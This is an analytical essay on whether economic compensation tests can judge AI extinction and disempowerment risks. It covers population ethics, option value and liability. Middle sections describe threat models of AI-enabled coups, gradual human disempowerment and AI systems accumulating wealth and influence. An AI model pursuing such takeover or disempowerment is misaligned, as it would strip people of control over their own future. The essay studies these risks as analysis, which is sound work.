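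Individual guesses vary much more. Growiec and Prettner take several from an undated list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun's guess is less than 0.01%, Yoshua Bengio's is 20%, Geoffrey Hinton's is 50% and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's is more than 95%. A group of forecasters with strong track records gives 0.38%.

| Study | Main assumptions | Largest acceptable risk |
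|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% |
| Jones | 10% growth, risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | The same, with half the death rate | 29% |
| Bostrom | 20 more years of life | 33% |
| Jones | 10% growth, nearly log utility | 35% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, log utility | 45% |
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life | 97% |

The researchers' median extinction risk of 5% to 10% is too high to be worth taking if AI only makes people richer and their risk aversion is 2 or more, but low enough if AI also doubles their lifespans. Someone who accepts the survey result therefore still needs a view on how much longer AI would let people live to decide whether it is worth the risk. The evidence about that is at least as thin as the evidence about extinction.

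The comparison is also rough because the limits apply to the risk of building advanced AI, while a forecast for 2100 includes the chance that nobody builds it by then. A forecaster who puts the risk at 5% and sees a 50% chance that advanced AI will be built must think building it carries a 10% risk. The guesses about "doom" may also include futures in which people survive but lose control. The limits in the table compare building AI with never building it, so a risk below the limit could still be a good reason to wait.

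### What one representative person hides

Suppose half the population has log utility and the other half has utility 7 − 1/c. In Jones's first model with a 1% yearly extinction risk, the first group wants to run the AI for 40 years and the second for only four and a half. For the second group, a 40-year run is about as bad as permanently losing 57% of their consumption. The first group can't compensate them, because the run's total risk is 33% and no amount of money makes up for a risk above 14.3% to people with the second utility function. The 40-year run would be best if everyone had log utility, but it fails the compensation test in this mixed population.

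Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the choice, and they think such people tend to be less averse to existential risk than the public. They suggest that their results for low risk aversion partly reflect this. In their model, lowering the planner's risk aversion from 1.5 to 1 (log utility) raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 45%.

Average consumption also doesn't show who receives the gain. When relative risk aversion is 2, Jones's best run raises average consumption by 57% at a 4.4% risk of extinction. Suppose one person in ten owns the AI and takes the entire gain. The owners then consume 6.7 times as much as before. The other nine tenths run the same risk with no gain, and would need about 38% more consumption to be as well off as before. The owners could pay for this and still be better off, so the run passes the compensation test.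 If they don't pay, nine people in ten are worse off and average utility falls. A model with one representative person assumes that everyone has already received a share.

In Bostrom's model, people are unequal in how many years they have left. If AI would add 20 years to every life, someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, and someone with 60 years left a risk of up to 25%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. At a 50% risk, though, the younger person's life expectancy would fall from 60 years to 40, and the older person's would rise from 5 to 12.5. The older person can't give the younger one any of those extra years as compensation.

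## Do people who would never be born count as losers?

Economists who study AI's extinction risk mostly count only people who are already alive, although Jones also tried giving more weight to future generations. Extinction would prevent all later births, and the compensation test doesn't count the people who would have been born. If humanity stayed at eight billion people who each lived 80 years, 100 million would be born every year, or 100 trillion in a million years.

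### No earlier wellbeing and no price

Compensation has to restore a loser's earlier wellbeing, and someone who has never existed had none. Nobody can ask them for a price either.

Someone who would die refuses every finite sum, so the compensation test puts an infinite price on their death. A person who is never born can neither accept nor refuse a sum, so the test gives no value for their loss. An analyst could enter zero, which assumes that they don't count, or infinity, which assumes that they count as much as someone who dies, but the test supports neither choice.

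Comparing whole lives reveals a loss when someone dies at 40 instead of 80, but not when someone is never born. Future people exist only if humanity survives, in which case they have lost nothing, so neither survival nor extinction contains a person whose life has gone worse because they were not born.

### Different policies, different people

Future people are a problem for the test even if humanity survives. Who is born depends on exactly when parents conceive, so almost any large policy eventually changes who exists. Parfit called the result the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes his example of a community that can either conserve or deplete its natural resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that. But the people who live in the worse period would almost certainly not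 have existed under conservation, because their ancestors would have had different children. As long as their lives are worth living, depletion isn't worse for any of them.

Depletion therefore passes the compensation test easily. People alive today would pay something for it, and the people who later live in poverty have no claim to compensation, because they could not have had a better life. Parfit thought that such a large fall in the quality of life must give us some reason to conserve, and most philosophers agree. A few accept that depletion is not wrong.

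### Pareto improvements when the population changes

It is only clear what counts as a Pareto improvement when the same people exist on both sides of the comparison. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2012) write that Pareto efficiency isn't well defined once the population can change. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, proposed two replacements. (This is Larry Jones, not the economist who studied AI risk.)

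The A-criterion compares only people who are alive in both outcomes. It ranks one outcome above another if at least one of these people is better off in it and none is worse off. The P-criterion compares everyone who might ever exist, and assigns each person a utility level for outcomes in which they are not born.

The A-criterion's implications for extinction depend on how extinction happens. In this model a person counts as alive in an outcome if they are born in it, so if AI killed everyone, the eight billion victims would count as losers but the descendants they would have had would not. Suppose instead that everyone alive today has no children, spends the money they save and ends up slightly happier. Nobody who exists in both outcomes is worse off, so this extinction counts as an improvement under the criterion. Sakamoto (2025), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*,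 points out that a world with only one person can rank above a world full of very happy people if that one person is even slightly happier in it.

Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez (2019), in *Efficiency and endogenous fertility*, reach a similar result in an economic model. They imagine a couple whose only child, Alex, will inherit everything, although they would have preferred two children who shared equally. Halving Alex's inheritance would make Alex worse off. But if a child born a month later is a different person, the couple could have had two other children instead, and Alex's loss would not count under the A-criterion because Alex is alive in only one of the outcomes. In the same way, the founders of a family can replace any descendants who would keep resources for themselves with others who would not. If people care about only a limited number of generations after their own, every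 plan that is efficient by this criterion makes the economy collapse in finite time.

The A-criterion can also contradict itself. Sakamoto gives a 1987 example by the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which three possible people each have a number for how well their life goes.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 1 | Not born |
| V | 1 | Not born | 2 |
| W | Not born | 2 | 1 |

Only Ann is alive in both U and V, and she prefers U. Only Cleo is alive in both V and W, and she prefers V. Only Ben is alive in both W and U, and he prefers W. The criterion therefore ranks U above V, V above W, and W above U. Gorman found the same kind of cycle in the two-way compensation test.

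Sakamoto finds a cycle even under a much stricter rule that doesn't let a single person decide each comparison. Under this rule, all but one of the possible people must be strictly better off, and the last must not prefer the other outcome. The cycle arises whatever the number of people.

The P-criterion gives a less strange result for extinction. Golosov and colleagues prove that if everyone in an outcome is better off than they would be unborn, any outcome that improves on it under this criterion must include all of them. Extinction therefore can't be an improvement on a future in which everyone has a good life.

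However, the analyst has to supply the utility of not being born. In one of their examples, a parent chooses how many children to have. The P-criterion cannot rule out any number from the parent's favourite up to the biological maximum if the children's lives are better than being unborn, or any number from the favourite down to none if their lives are worse. Whether future people should exist therefore depends on a number that nobody can observe. Using each person's own preference instead of one number for everybody causes a different problem, because according to Sakamoto the criterion would then favour removing rich people who wish they had never been born and keeping very poor people who are glad to be alive.

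Combining the P-criterion with the compensation test would make matters worse, because nobody can pay a person who doesn't exist. If possible people count as losers, any change that prevents even one good life fails the test, including a couple's decision to stop at two children. Almost every large policy also replaces some future people with others. Case A would fail because AI would change people's working lives and so when they have children, and cancelling the AI project would fail for the same reason.

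### Peace, 99% deaths and 100% deaths

In 1984 Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best outcome and the war that kills everyone is the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars.

With eight billion people alive, the first gap, between nobody dying and 99% dying, is 7.92 billion deaths. The second, between 99% and everyone dying, is 80 million. On a person-affecting view, which holds that nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone, the first gap is about 99 times as large as the second. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, whenever they live, so the second gap also includes the people who would never be born. If the survivors would have rebuilt and humanity would have lasted another million years, that is 100 trillion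 people, which makes the second gap more than 12,000 times as large as the first. Parfit thought the second gap was much larger, and noted that the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.

The compensation test is closer to the person-affecting view, because it requires an identifiable loser. The main argument against that view is that it also counts depletion as acceptable. The total view counts depletion as wrong, but it ranks an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller population of very happy people, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

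One view that falls in between is the critical-level view, which Tarsney and Thomas (2020) describe in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. It subtracts a fixed amount from each person's wellbeing before adding up the total, so an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above that level. If future lives fell below the level, preventing them would make the world better.

The average view ranks outcomes by average wellbeing instead of the total. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise all of them to 2 or create new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better if we create more than about 6.7 billion. On the average view it is never better, because the average can't rise above 1.5 however many we create.

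Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view behaves like a critical-level view if enough other lives are unaffected by the choice. There may be enough past people and animals for this. The critical level is then the average wellbeing of those unaffected lives. If future people would be better off than that average, even the average view gives a lot of weight to preventing extinction.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

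Parfit's answer relies on the surviving 1% having enough descendants to replace the people who died. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the total view for the sake of argument but question this assumption, and consider three models of how many children people have.

In the first model, social norms set family size regardless of wages or land. A disaster that kills 99% of people then leaves the population 99% smaller than it would have been, for as long as the norms last. The first gap, between no disaster and one that kills 99%, includes 99% of all future people. The second, between that disaster and one that kills everyone, includes only 1%. So the first gap is 99 times as large even on the total view, just as it is if we count only people alive today.

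The second model comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, gets richer and has more children, until the population returns to its original size. This is the only one of the three models that clearly supports Parfit. Alexandrie and Eden note that economists consider the model irrelevant to modern families, who have had fewer children as they have grown richer. It could become relevant again if people who want large families gradually outnumber the rest, or if AI drives growth until energy or land runs short.

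The third is the Barro–Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility. Survivors of a disaster earn higher wages because workers are scarce. Higher wages let people afford more children, but also make it more expensive to take time off work to raise them. With the numbers that Alexandrie and Eden use, the second effect outweighs the first after a large disaster. If more than about 13% of people die, the population is permanently reduced by an even larger percentage. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on the exact figures.

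One of their results doesn't depend on those figures. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of all people and destroys half of all machines and buildings. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages stay the same. In standard economic models, parents then have as many children as they would have had without the war, and the population stays half as large as it would have been.

All this narrows the gap between killing 99% and killing everyone, but doesn't close it. If we leave out the people alive today, that gap is still larger than the one between killing no one and killing 99%, as long as the survivors can expect to regain more than half of the future population. An even chance of full recovery is just enough, even if the population otherwise stays at 1% for good. The pessimistic models also have to hold for a very long time. Norms about family size have changed greatly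 in the past two centuries, so it would be surprising if they kept a population at 80 million for a million years. But an AI that had killed 99% of people might not let the rest rebuild.

### What the living should pay for their own safety

A government may not need to settle whether people who would never be born count as losers to justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the interests of people alive today are enough. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of about 1.85% over ten years.

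They propose that the United States fund vaccine research, monitoring for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy, AI safety research and other measures. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years and the discount rate is 7% | $646 billion |
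| Share that goes to Americans already alive (80%) | $517 billion |

The measures pass the compensation test even if future generations count for nothing. If everyone paid an equal share, each person would pay about $1,200 over the decade for protection worth nearly $1,600, so the average person would need no compensation.

Most of these inputs are cautious. With the values Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits to all Americans are more than 20 times the costs. The risk reduction is the weakest input because it rests on their judgement of what seems plausible, not on data. On the cautious figures, the measures must cut the risk by at least about 0.08 points for the benefits to living Americans to cover the cost. AI safety has more room for error because they expect it to cost at most $10 billion of the total, which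 would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000.

### What they would pay for the sake of the future

Some measures would do little for people alive today but might save humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Greaves (2014) points out in *The social disvalue of premature deaths* that the usual value of a life counts only what the victim loses, not the effects on everyone else. That value therefore can't justify the cost of a refuge.

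Shulman and Thornley therefore suggest adding altruistic willingness to pay, which is what people would give up to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when something they care about morally is lost. When the US Department of Justice assessed rules on disabled access, it similarly considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

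This brings living people's preferences into the test, but not the unborn themselves. The $1.65 billion stays the same whether extinction would prevent a thousand lives or 100 trillion, unless the number changes how much living people care. Similarly, valuing Lazarus's home by asking his neighbours what they would donate to save it would give his loss no weight if they didn't care about him.

People's concern for the future also depends on how they are asked about it. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley take this as a sign that arguments could persuade many people to pay more. The wording of the question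 could therefore also change the sum in the calculation several times over.

Shulman and Thornley answer two other objections. The first is that economists often leave altruism out of cost-benefit analysis, because people who care about others' benefits also care about their costs, and the two tend to cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't have to pay for today's refuges, so there is no cost to them to subtract. The second objection is that charities, not governments, should pay for people's moral causes. They reply that many people would contribute only if they knew that others would too, and a government can guarantee that.

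Shulman and Thornley see the limits on this spending as an advantage. A government that gave full weight to 100 trillion possible people might cut pensions to build underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify funding the most effective measures, so going further would reduce the risk only slightly more. But on the total view, with 100 trillion lives at stake, reducing extinction risk by another 0.01 percentage points is equivalent to saving ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

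Adding altruism is riskier for the test when people must accept a danger instead of paying to remove one. Take someone with average consumption and Jones's utility function 7 − 1/c, who minds the loss of humanity's future *k* times as much as the loss of their own life. Their own life is worth 6 on this scale, and a 50% rise in consumption brings their utility to 6.33. They should accept case C if

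0.99 × 6.33 − 0.01 × 6k ≥ 6

This holds if *k* is at most about 4.5. Above that, they need more than the 50% increase that AI provides. If *k* is above 15.5, no amount of money is enough, because their utility can't exceed 7. Many parents would say they care about the survival of humanity far more than that. If even one of them means it, the total compensation is infinite and case C fails.

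## Does the test work when people survive but the loss is permanent?

In case E, AI makes people 50% richer on average and nobody dies, but humanity permanently loses control of its future. The compensation test can still give an answer because there are people alive to pay and receive compensation. Case E may count as an improvement under the test even if most people end up worse off and are never compensated.

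### Catastrophes that leave survivors

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) argues that a definition based on extinction leaves out other outcomes that could be about as bad. Survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might rule the world permanently. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.

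The word "expected" matters because nobody can be sure that a loss is permanent. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. Humanity could still reach its best possible future, but its prospects are far worse, so she counts the takeover as a catastrophe even if a revolt later succeeds. She also notes that people who doubt that extinction would be very bad may still think that a permanent dictatorship would be.

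A small group could use AI to take control. *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, but a dictator with sufficiently advanced AI might not need them.

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and governments are funded mostly by their citizens' taxes. If AI does the work, companies that keep humans in charge lose out to companies that don't, and a government funded by AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

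Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Case E is closer to relative disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the condition that people must also permanently lack any realistic way to get their influence back, which separates disempowerment from an ordinary dictatorship.

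The gradual version is a hypothesis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose their influence.

### Applying the test to case E

Suppose 100 people each consume $40,000 a year. AI raises the average to $60,000, but one person takes control and keeps the whole gain of $2 million a year, while the other 99 stay at $40,000. The ruler could pay each of them up to about $20,200 a year, so case E passes the test if they would accept less than that on average as compensation for losing self-government.

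The test assumes that the losers still exist, that money is worth something to them, and that the gainers can afford to pay. Here the losers do exist, but whether money helps them depends on what they have lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three kinds of disempowerment identified by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems might dominate people, take over the main role in deciding humanity's future, or undermine people's power to get what they want. Someone who has lost only a say in the future can still enjoy a bigger house, but money does much less for someone who can no longer use it to get what they want.

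Money is also less useful if the ruler can take it back. Suppose the yearly payments have a 10% chance each year of stopping for good. Someone with 40 years left can expect about ten payments instead of 40, so each payment must be about four times as large to give the same expected total.

The ruler in case E can afford to compensate the losers but doesn't have to. In case A voters could still tax the winners later, but in case E the ruler controls the taxes. Hicks's defence of the test is weak in case E because nobody can make the ruler keep a deal.

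*Position* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It compares governments without this incentive to states that live on oil revenue, and says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Rulers might instead share a lot of money but very little power, as in the Gulf states. If AI made the economy 100 times larger, a ruler could double everyone's present income for about 1% of output, so even a ruler with only slight goodwill might do it.

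But people would then depend on that goodwill indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens who live on government payments have less influence over the government, and the government has more influence over them. A law passed in advance helps only as long as something makes the state obey it.

Whether the loss is permanent hardly affects the test's result. Because of the non-identity problem, almost no one born after case E counts as a loser, so nearly all the losers are people alive at the start. Unless these people care about later generations, they need no more compensation for a loss that lasts a million years than for one that ends when the last of them dies.

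### What would people accept for self-government?

Economists have tried to put a price on part of what people in case E lose. In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) asked people in eight countries to choose between imaginary societies that differed in income, safety, free elections and other features. They used these choices to calculate how much extra income would make up for having no free elections. The average American needed twice the country's average income, while the average respondent in urban China needed a quarter of the average income there.

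The same economists had earlier surveyed people in Brazil, France and the United States. According to the University of Barcelona's *Citizens would only give up free elections*, incomes in those countries would have to triple before people would give up free elections.

In the example with 100 people, if the price is a quarter of income, each person gets $10,000. The ruler could pay everyone and keep about $1 million a year, so case E passes. If the price is twice income, each person gets $80,000 and the total is $7.9 million, so case E fails.

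The compensation needed also rises as people get richer. Adserà and colleagues found that elections mattered about as much to people at every level of imagined income, but extra money mattered less at high incomes, so it took more money to make up for losing elections. In the extreme case, no amount of money is enough. This can happen under Jones's utility function, 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the average. If an average person's consumption would have to triple to make up for the loss, the loss is worth two thirds of a unit of utility. Someone who already consumes 50% more than average would gain less than that from any amount of money.

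The order of events therefore matters. An average person who consumes $40,000 a year would give up self-government for $120,000 a year. If AI first raises that person's consumption to $60,000 and the loss of control comes later, no amount would be enough. With log utility, the amount needed would instead rise to $180,000.

These prices are at best rough guides to case E. A country that abolishes elections may restore them, whereas the loss in case E is permanent, which should raise the price. On the other hand, elections might continue in case E without affecting anything important, and people who didn't notice the difference would ask for no compensation.

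### When the change alters what people want

Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. If AI systems produce most news, entertainment and companionship, they could change how much people care about governing themselves. The survey is consistent with this. Differences between countries account for more than half of the explained variation in how much people value free elections, compared with about a quarter for income and safety.

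Suppose that before losing self-government, people would ask for $80,000 a year to accept the loss, but after living without it for 20 years they would ask for only $10,000. If everyone receives an extra $20,000 a year, case E fails the test by their earlier preferences and passes by their later ones.

If the test uses the preferences people had before a change, rulers can't pass it by changing people's minds. But those preferences can also block changes that people would later be glad of. For example, a man who enjoys being the legal master of his household might demand a huge sum to accept equality with his wife, and later be happier as her equal.

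Using the later preferences has a worse flaw, because persuading people, or subjecting them to propaganda, may be cheaper than compensating them. A ruler who convinced everyone that self-government was worthless would owe them nothing. Requiring a change to pass the test under both the earlier and the later preferences would prevent this, but it would also block equality in the marriage.

How the preferences changed seems to matter. People who come to trust AI advice because it has served them well are in a different position from people whom a government has cut off from any other view. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, similarly holds that deferring to an AI is not in itself a problem. But the compensation test takes preferences as given, so it can't distinguish good reasons for changing one's mind from bad ones.

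### AI systems as gainers

So far only humans have counted as gainers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to control a growing share of the economy, and think some may effectively own themselves. If those systems count as gainers, the test can give a very different result.

Suppose the 100 people share the gain in case E equally and each consume $60,000 a year, but each would need $120,000 a year to make up for the loss of control. Together they are $6 million a year short, so case E fails. If AI systems also gain $10 million a year from the change, they could cover the shortfall and keep $4 million, so case E passes even if the AI systems pay nothing.

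Smaller decisions could have the same result. AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, and people who had become poor would put a low price on what they lost, as Lazarus did. The test could then approve displacing people one piece of land at a time.

The case for counting AI systems is that humanity may not be the only thing that matters. Greaves argues that replacing humans with other intelligent, sentient beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. If an AI system can have a good or bad life, ignoring its gains because it isn't human looks arbitrary.

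But the ability to pay is not evidence of having a life that can go well. A trading program can bid for electricity whether or not it feels anything. Cost-benefit analysts count a company's profits because people own the company, and they can treat an AI system that people own the same way. Kulveit and colleagues worry about an economy that grows by performing calculations for goals irrelevant to humans, which they regard as an enormous loss of human potential.

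Even if AI systems are sentient, Greaves's argument supports counting their wellbeing, not their dollars. The compensation test counts dollars, so a rich system with little wellbeing would affect the result far more than a poor one that suffered greatly.

Lawyers may give AI systems the means to pay before anyone settles whether those systems are sentient. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, which could hold assets that AI systems use. It responds to the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment by arguing that AI will become an important part of the economy anyway and that some of the remedies must be political. An analyst who simply adds up bids would include AI systems that own property in the compensation test, though owning property doesn't have to give them a place in it.

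Leaving out AI systems that don't exist yet solves only part of the problem, because once they exist they would count in the next decision. If humanity hands over control in many steps, each step could add wealthy AI systems that gain from the next step and help it pass the test.

### The value of waiting

A test that compares case E only with a world without AI also ignores the choice to wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this problem for natural areas. Clearing a forest can't be undone, so preserving it now keeps open the choice of whether to clear it later. That choice is valuable if people will learn more before they have to make it. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value.

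The same reasoning applies to handing control of the economy to AI systems. Suppose there are two periods and nobody can undo the handover. Each person gains $5,000 in the first period. By the start of the second, everyone will know whether the systems are safe. There is an 80% chance that they are, in which case each person gains another $10,000. If they are unsafe, people lose control, and each person would need $30,000 to make up for it.

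| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | $5,000 | 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $30,000 = $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Never hand over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then hand over only if safe | 0 | 0.8 × $10,000 = $8,000 | $8,000 |

An immediate handover passes the before-the-fact test by $7,000 a person when compared with never handing over. Yet everyone would do better to wait. Waiting costs each person the first period's $5,000, but the information it brings is worth $6,000 because it lets them avoid a 20% chance of losing $30,000.

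The same comparison can also lead us to reject a project too soon. If there is a 40% chance that the systems are unsafe, an immediate handover loses $1,000 on average and fails the test. Waiting is still worth $6,000, because there is a 60% chance that the systems will prove safe.

Nobody in this example dislikes risk for its own sake. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that option value doesn't depend on risk aversion and is never negative, since people can always ignore what they learn. Waiting isn't always best, though. An immediate handover would be better if the first period's gain were more than $6,000, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if people can't learn from it. If people could undo the handover after the first period, they should start at once and expect $13,000.

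The analyst can account for this in the compensation test by comparing an immediate handover with waiting, rather than with never handing over. The immediate handover then fails the test by $1,000 a person.

### How slowly should society adopt a risky technology?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

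In their example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that have switched are then stuck with damages of one to five times what they produce. By their formula, the estimated chance of a future disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The best plan introduces the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and takes about 40 years to reach the whole economy, even though the planner in the model is indifferent to risk.

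If the new technology's growth rate is 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the technology more powerful and so more damaging if it goes wrong. It also gives the distant future more weight, so a short delay matters less. Private companies will adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

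These numbers illustrate the model and aren't forecasts. The model leaves out some costs of delay, such as the deaths in Bostrom's timing model, and assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if people learn about harms by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because the harms come to light sooner. This argument works well for harms that people can notice and correct, such as bad medical advice, but it is much weaker for case E, where the first clear evidence of the harm might come too late to reverse it.

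Years without a disaster are also less reassuring if people are losing control gradually. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI has secretly made permanent, while its subjects reasonably go on hoping to overthrow it. People who are slowly losing influence in a booming economy could make a similar mistake, growing more confident after 40 years without a disaster when they had already lost the option to turn back.

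## Can courts and insurers charge for a harm that leaves no one to sue?

The usual legal remedy when companies adopt a dangerous technology too quickly is liability, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it afterwards. A company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm. Liability can't work this way for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, to hear the case or to pay.

### Paying afterwards

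Suppose a company can spend $60,000 to remove a 1% chance of an accident that would do $10 million of damage. If it must pay for the damage, removing the risk saves it $100,000 on average, so it spends the money. A government that wants more safety can therefore raise the damages that companies must pay, as Radin explains in *Compensation and Commensurability* (1993).

American courts sometimes use the same arithmetic to decide whether someone was careless. Judge Learned Hand proposed it in 1947, in a case about an unattended barge. Under the Hand rule, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

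The incentive weakens if the company can't pay. A company with only $2 million can't lose more than that, so a 1% chance of being sued costs it $20,000 on average, and it will keep its $60,000. If nobody can sue, the expected cost is zero.

Even if a court survived an extinction, American law would let it award little. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, notes that a dead person's estate can't claim damages for the death itself. Relatives can claim for their own losses, and the estate can claim for pain the victim felt before dying. But someone who instantly kills a person with no family or loved ones will usually owe nothing. By this reasoning, no damages would be owed for a quick extinction, although Broome's after-the-fact test puts an infinite price on each death.

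Radin describes another purpose of damages, which she calls redress. The payment shows the victim that other people take their rights seriously, and it makes the wrongdoer acknowledge the wrong. The payment doesn't have to equal the harm, but like DeMartino's apologies, it needs somebody to receive it.

### The collider lawsuits

People have already asked courts to prevent the end of the world. In 2008 CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider, which collides subatomic particles at very high energies. Most physicists expected any microscopic black holes it made to evaporate, but a few critics feared that one might survive, grow inside the Earth and eventually swallow the planet. Johnson follows their lawsuits up to November 2009.

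| Court | What the plaintiffs wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | An order against CERN | The court dismissed the case because a treaty gives CERN immunity |
| Germany | An order making the government use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation | The plaintiffs lost and appealed to the constitutional court |
| European Court of Human Rights | A temporary halt | The court refused in a short e-mail that gave no reasons |
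| Hawaii (US federal court) | A US environmental review before the collider started | The judge dismissed the case because the US role in the project was too small to give her jurisdiction |

The judge in Hawaii, Helen Gillmor, wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics. None of these courts decided whether the collider was safe. The collider has produced collisions since late 2009 without any visible disaster, though Johnson points out that a small black hole could grow unnoticed for a long time.

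If a court had reached the question, it would have had a precedent for stopping the machine. In 1946 an American appeals court considered a coal mine that might cause a landslide onto a railway. The trial judge had let the digging continue, partly because a slide would kill people only if a train was passing at the time. The appeals court reversed the decision and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

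Taken literally, that principle would let anyone stop almost anything. Johnson worries that frivolous objectors could use it to halt any research too complicated for a judge to follow. He also thinks that if courts refuse such cases, scientists will be the only judges of risks they impose on everyone else. He proposes that judges examine what they can understand, such as whether the experts have a stake in the answer or have neglected warnings, and how likely the experts are to have made a mistake.

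### Posner's estimate

Richard Posner, the judge and legal scholar who compared business losses to losing lottery tickets, had earlier tried to calculate whether such experiments are worth the risk. He studied an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, which some feared might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

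Posner valued each life at $50,000, multiplied by six billion people, and doubled the result to account roughly for future generations. That gave $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year for ten years. Johnson repeated the calculation with slightly different guesses.

| Item | Posner | Johnson's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits over ten years | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
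| Cost of building and running the collider | −$1.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Expected loss from extinction | −$0.5 billion | −$0.35 billion |
| Net benefit | −$0.1 billion | +$0.95 billion |

Johnson raised the yearly benefits from $250 million to $350 million and cut the value of a life to $35,000. Either change alone turns the loss into a gain. He reported a gain of $1.1 billion, apparently because he left out the doubling for future generations. Posner admitted that he had plucked his own figure for the benefits "out of the air", so Johnson's guess is no worse.

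Johnson also objects to valuing a life at $50,000. Studies of wages suggested about $5 million, but Posner thought people would ask for disproportionately little to accept a tiny risk. Johnson replies that a death is just as bad if it was unlikely, and that the lower figure only builds people's poor judgement of small risks into the calculation. Jones's utility functions support Johnson's view, because the price per unit of risk in them levels off above zero as the risk shrinks. At $5 million per life, the expected loss is $30 billion even without counting future generations, and the experiment fails the test by a wide margin.

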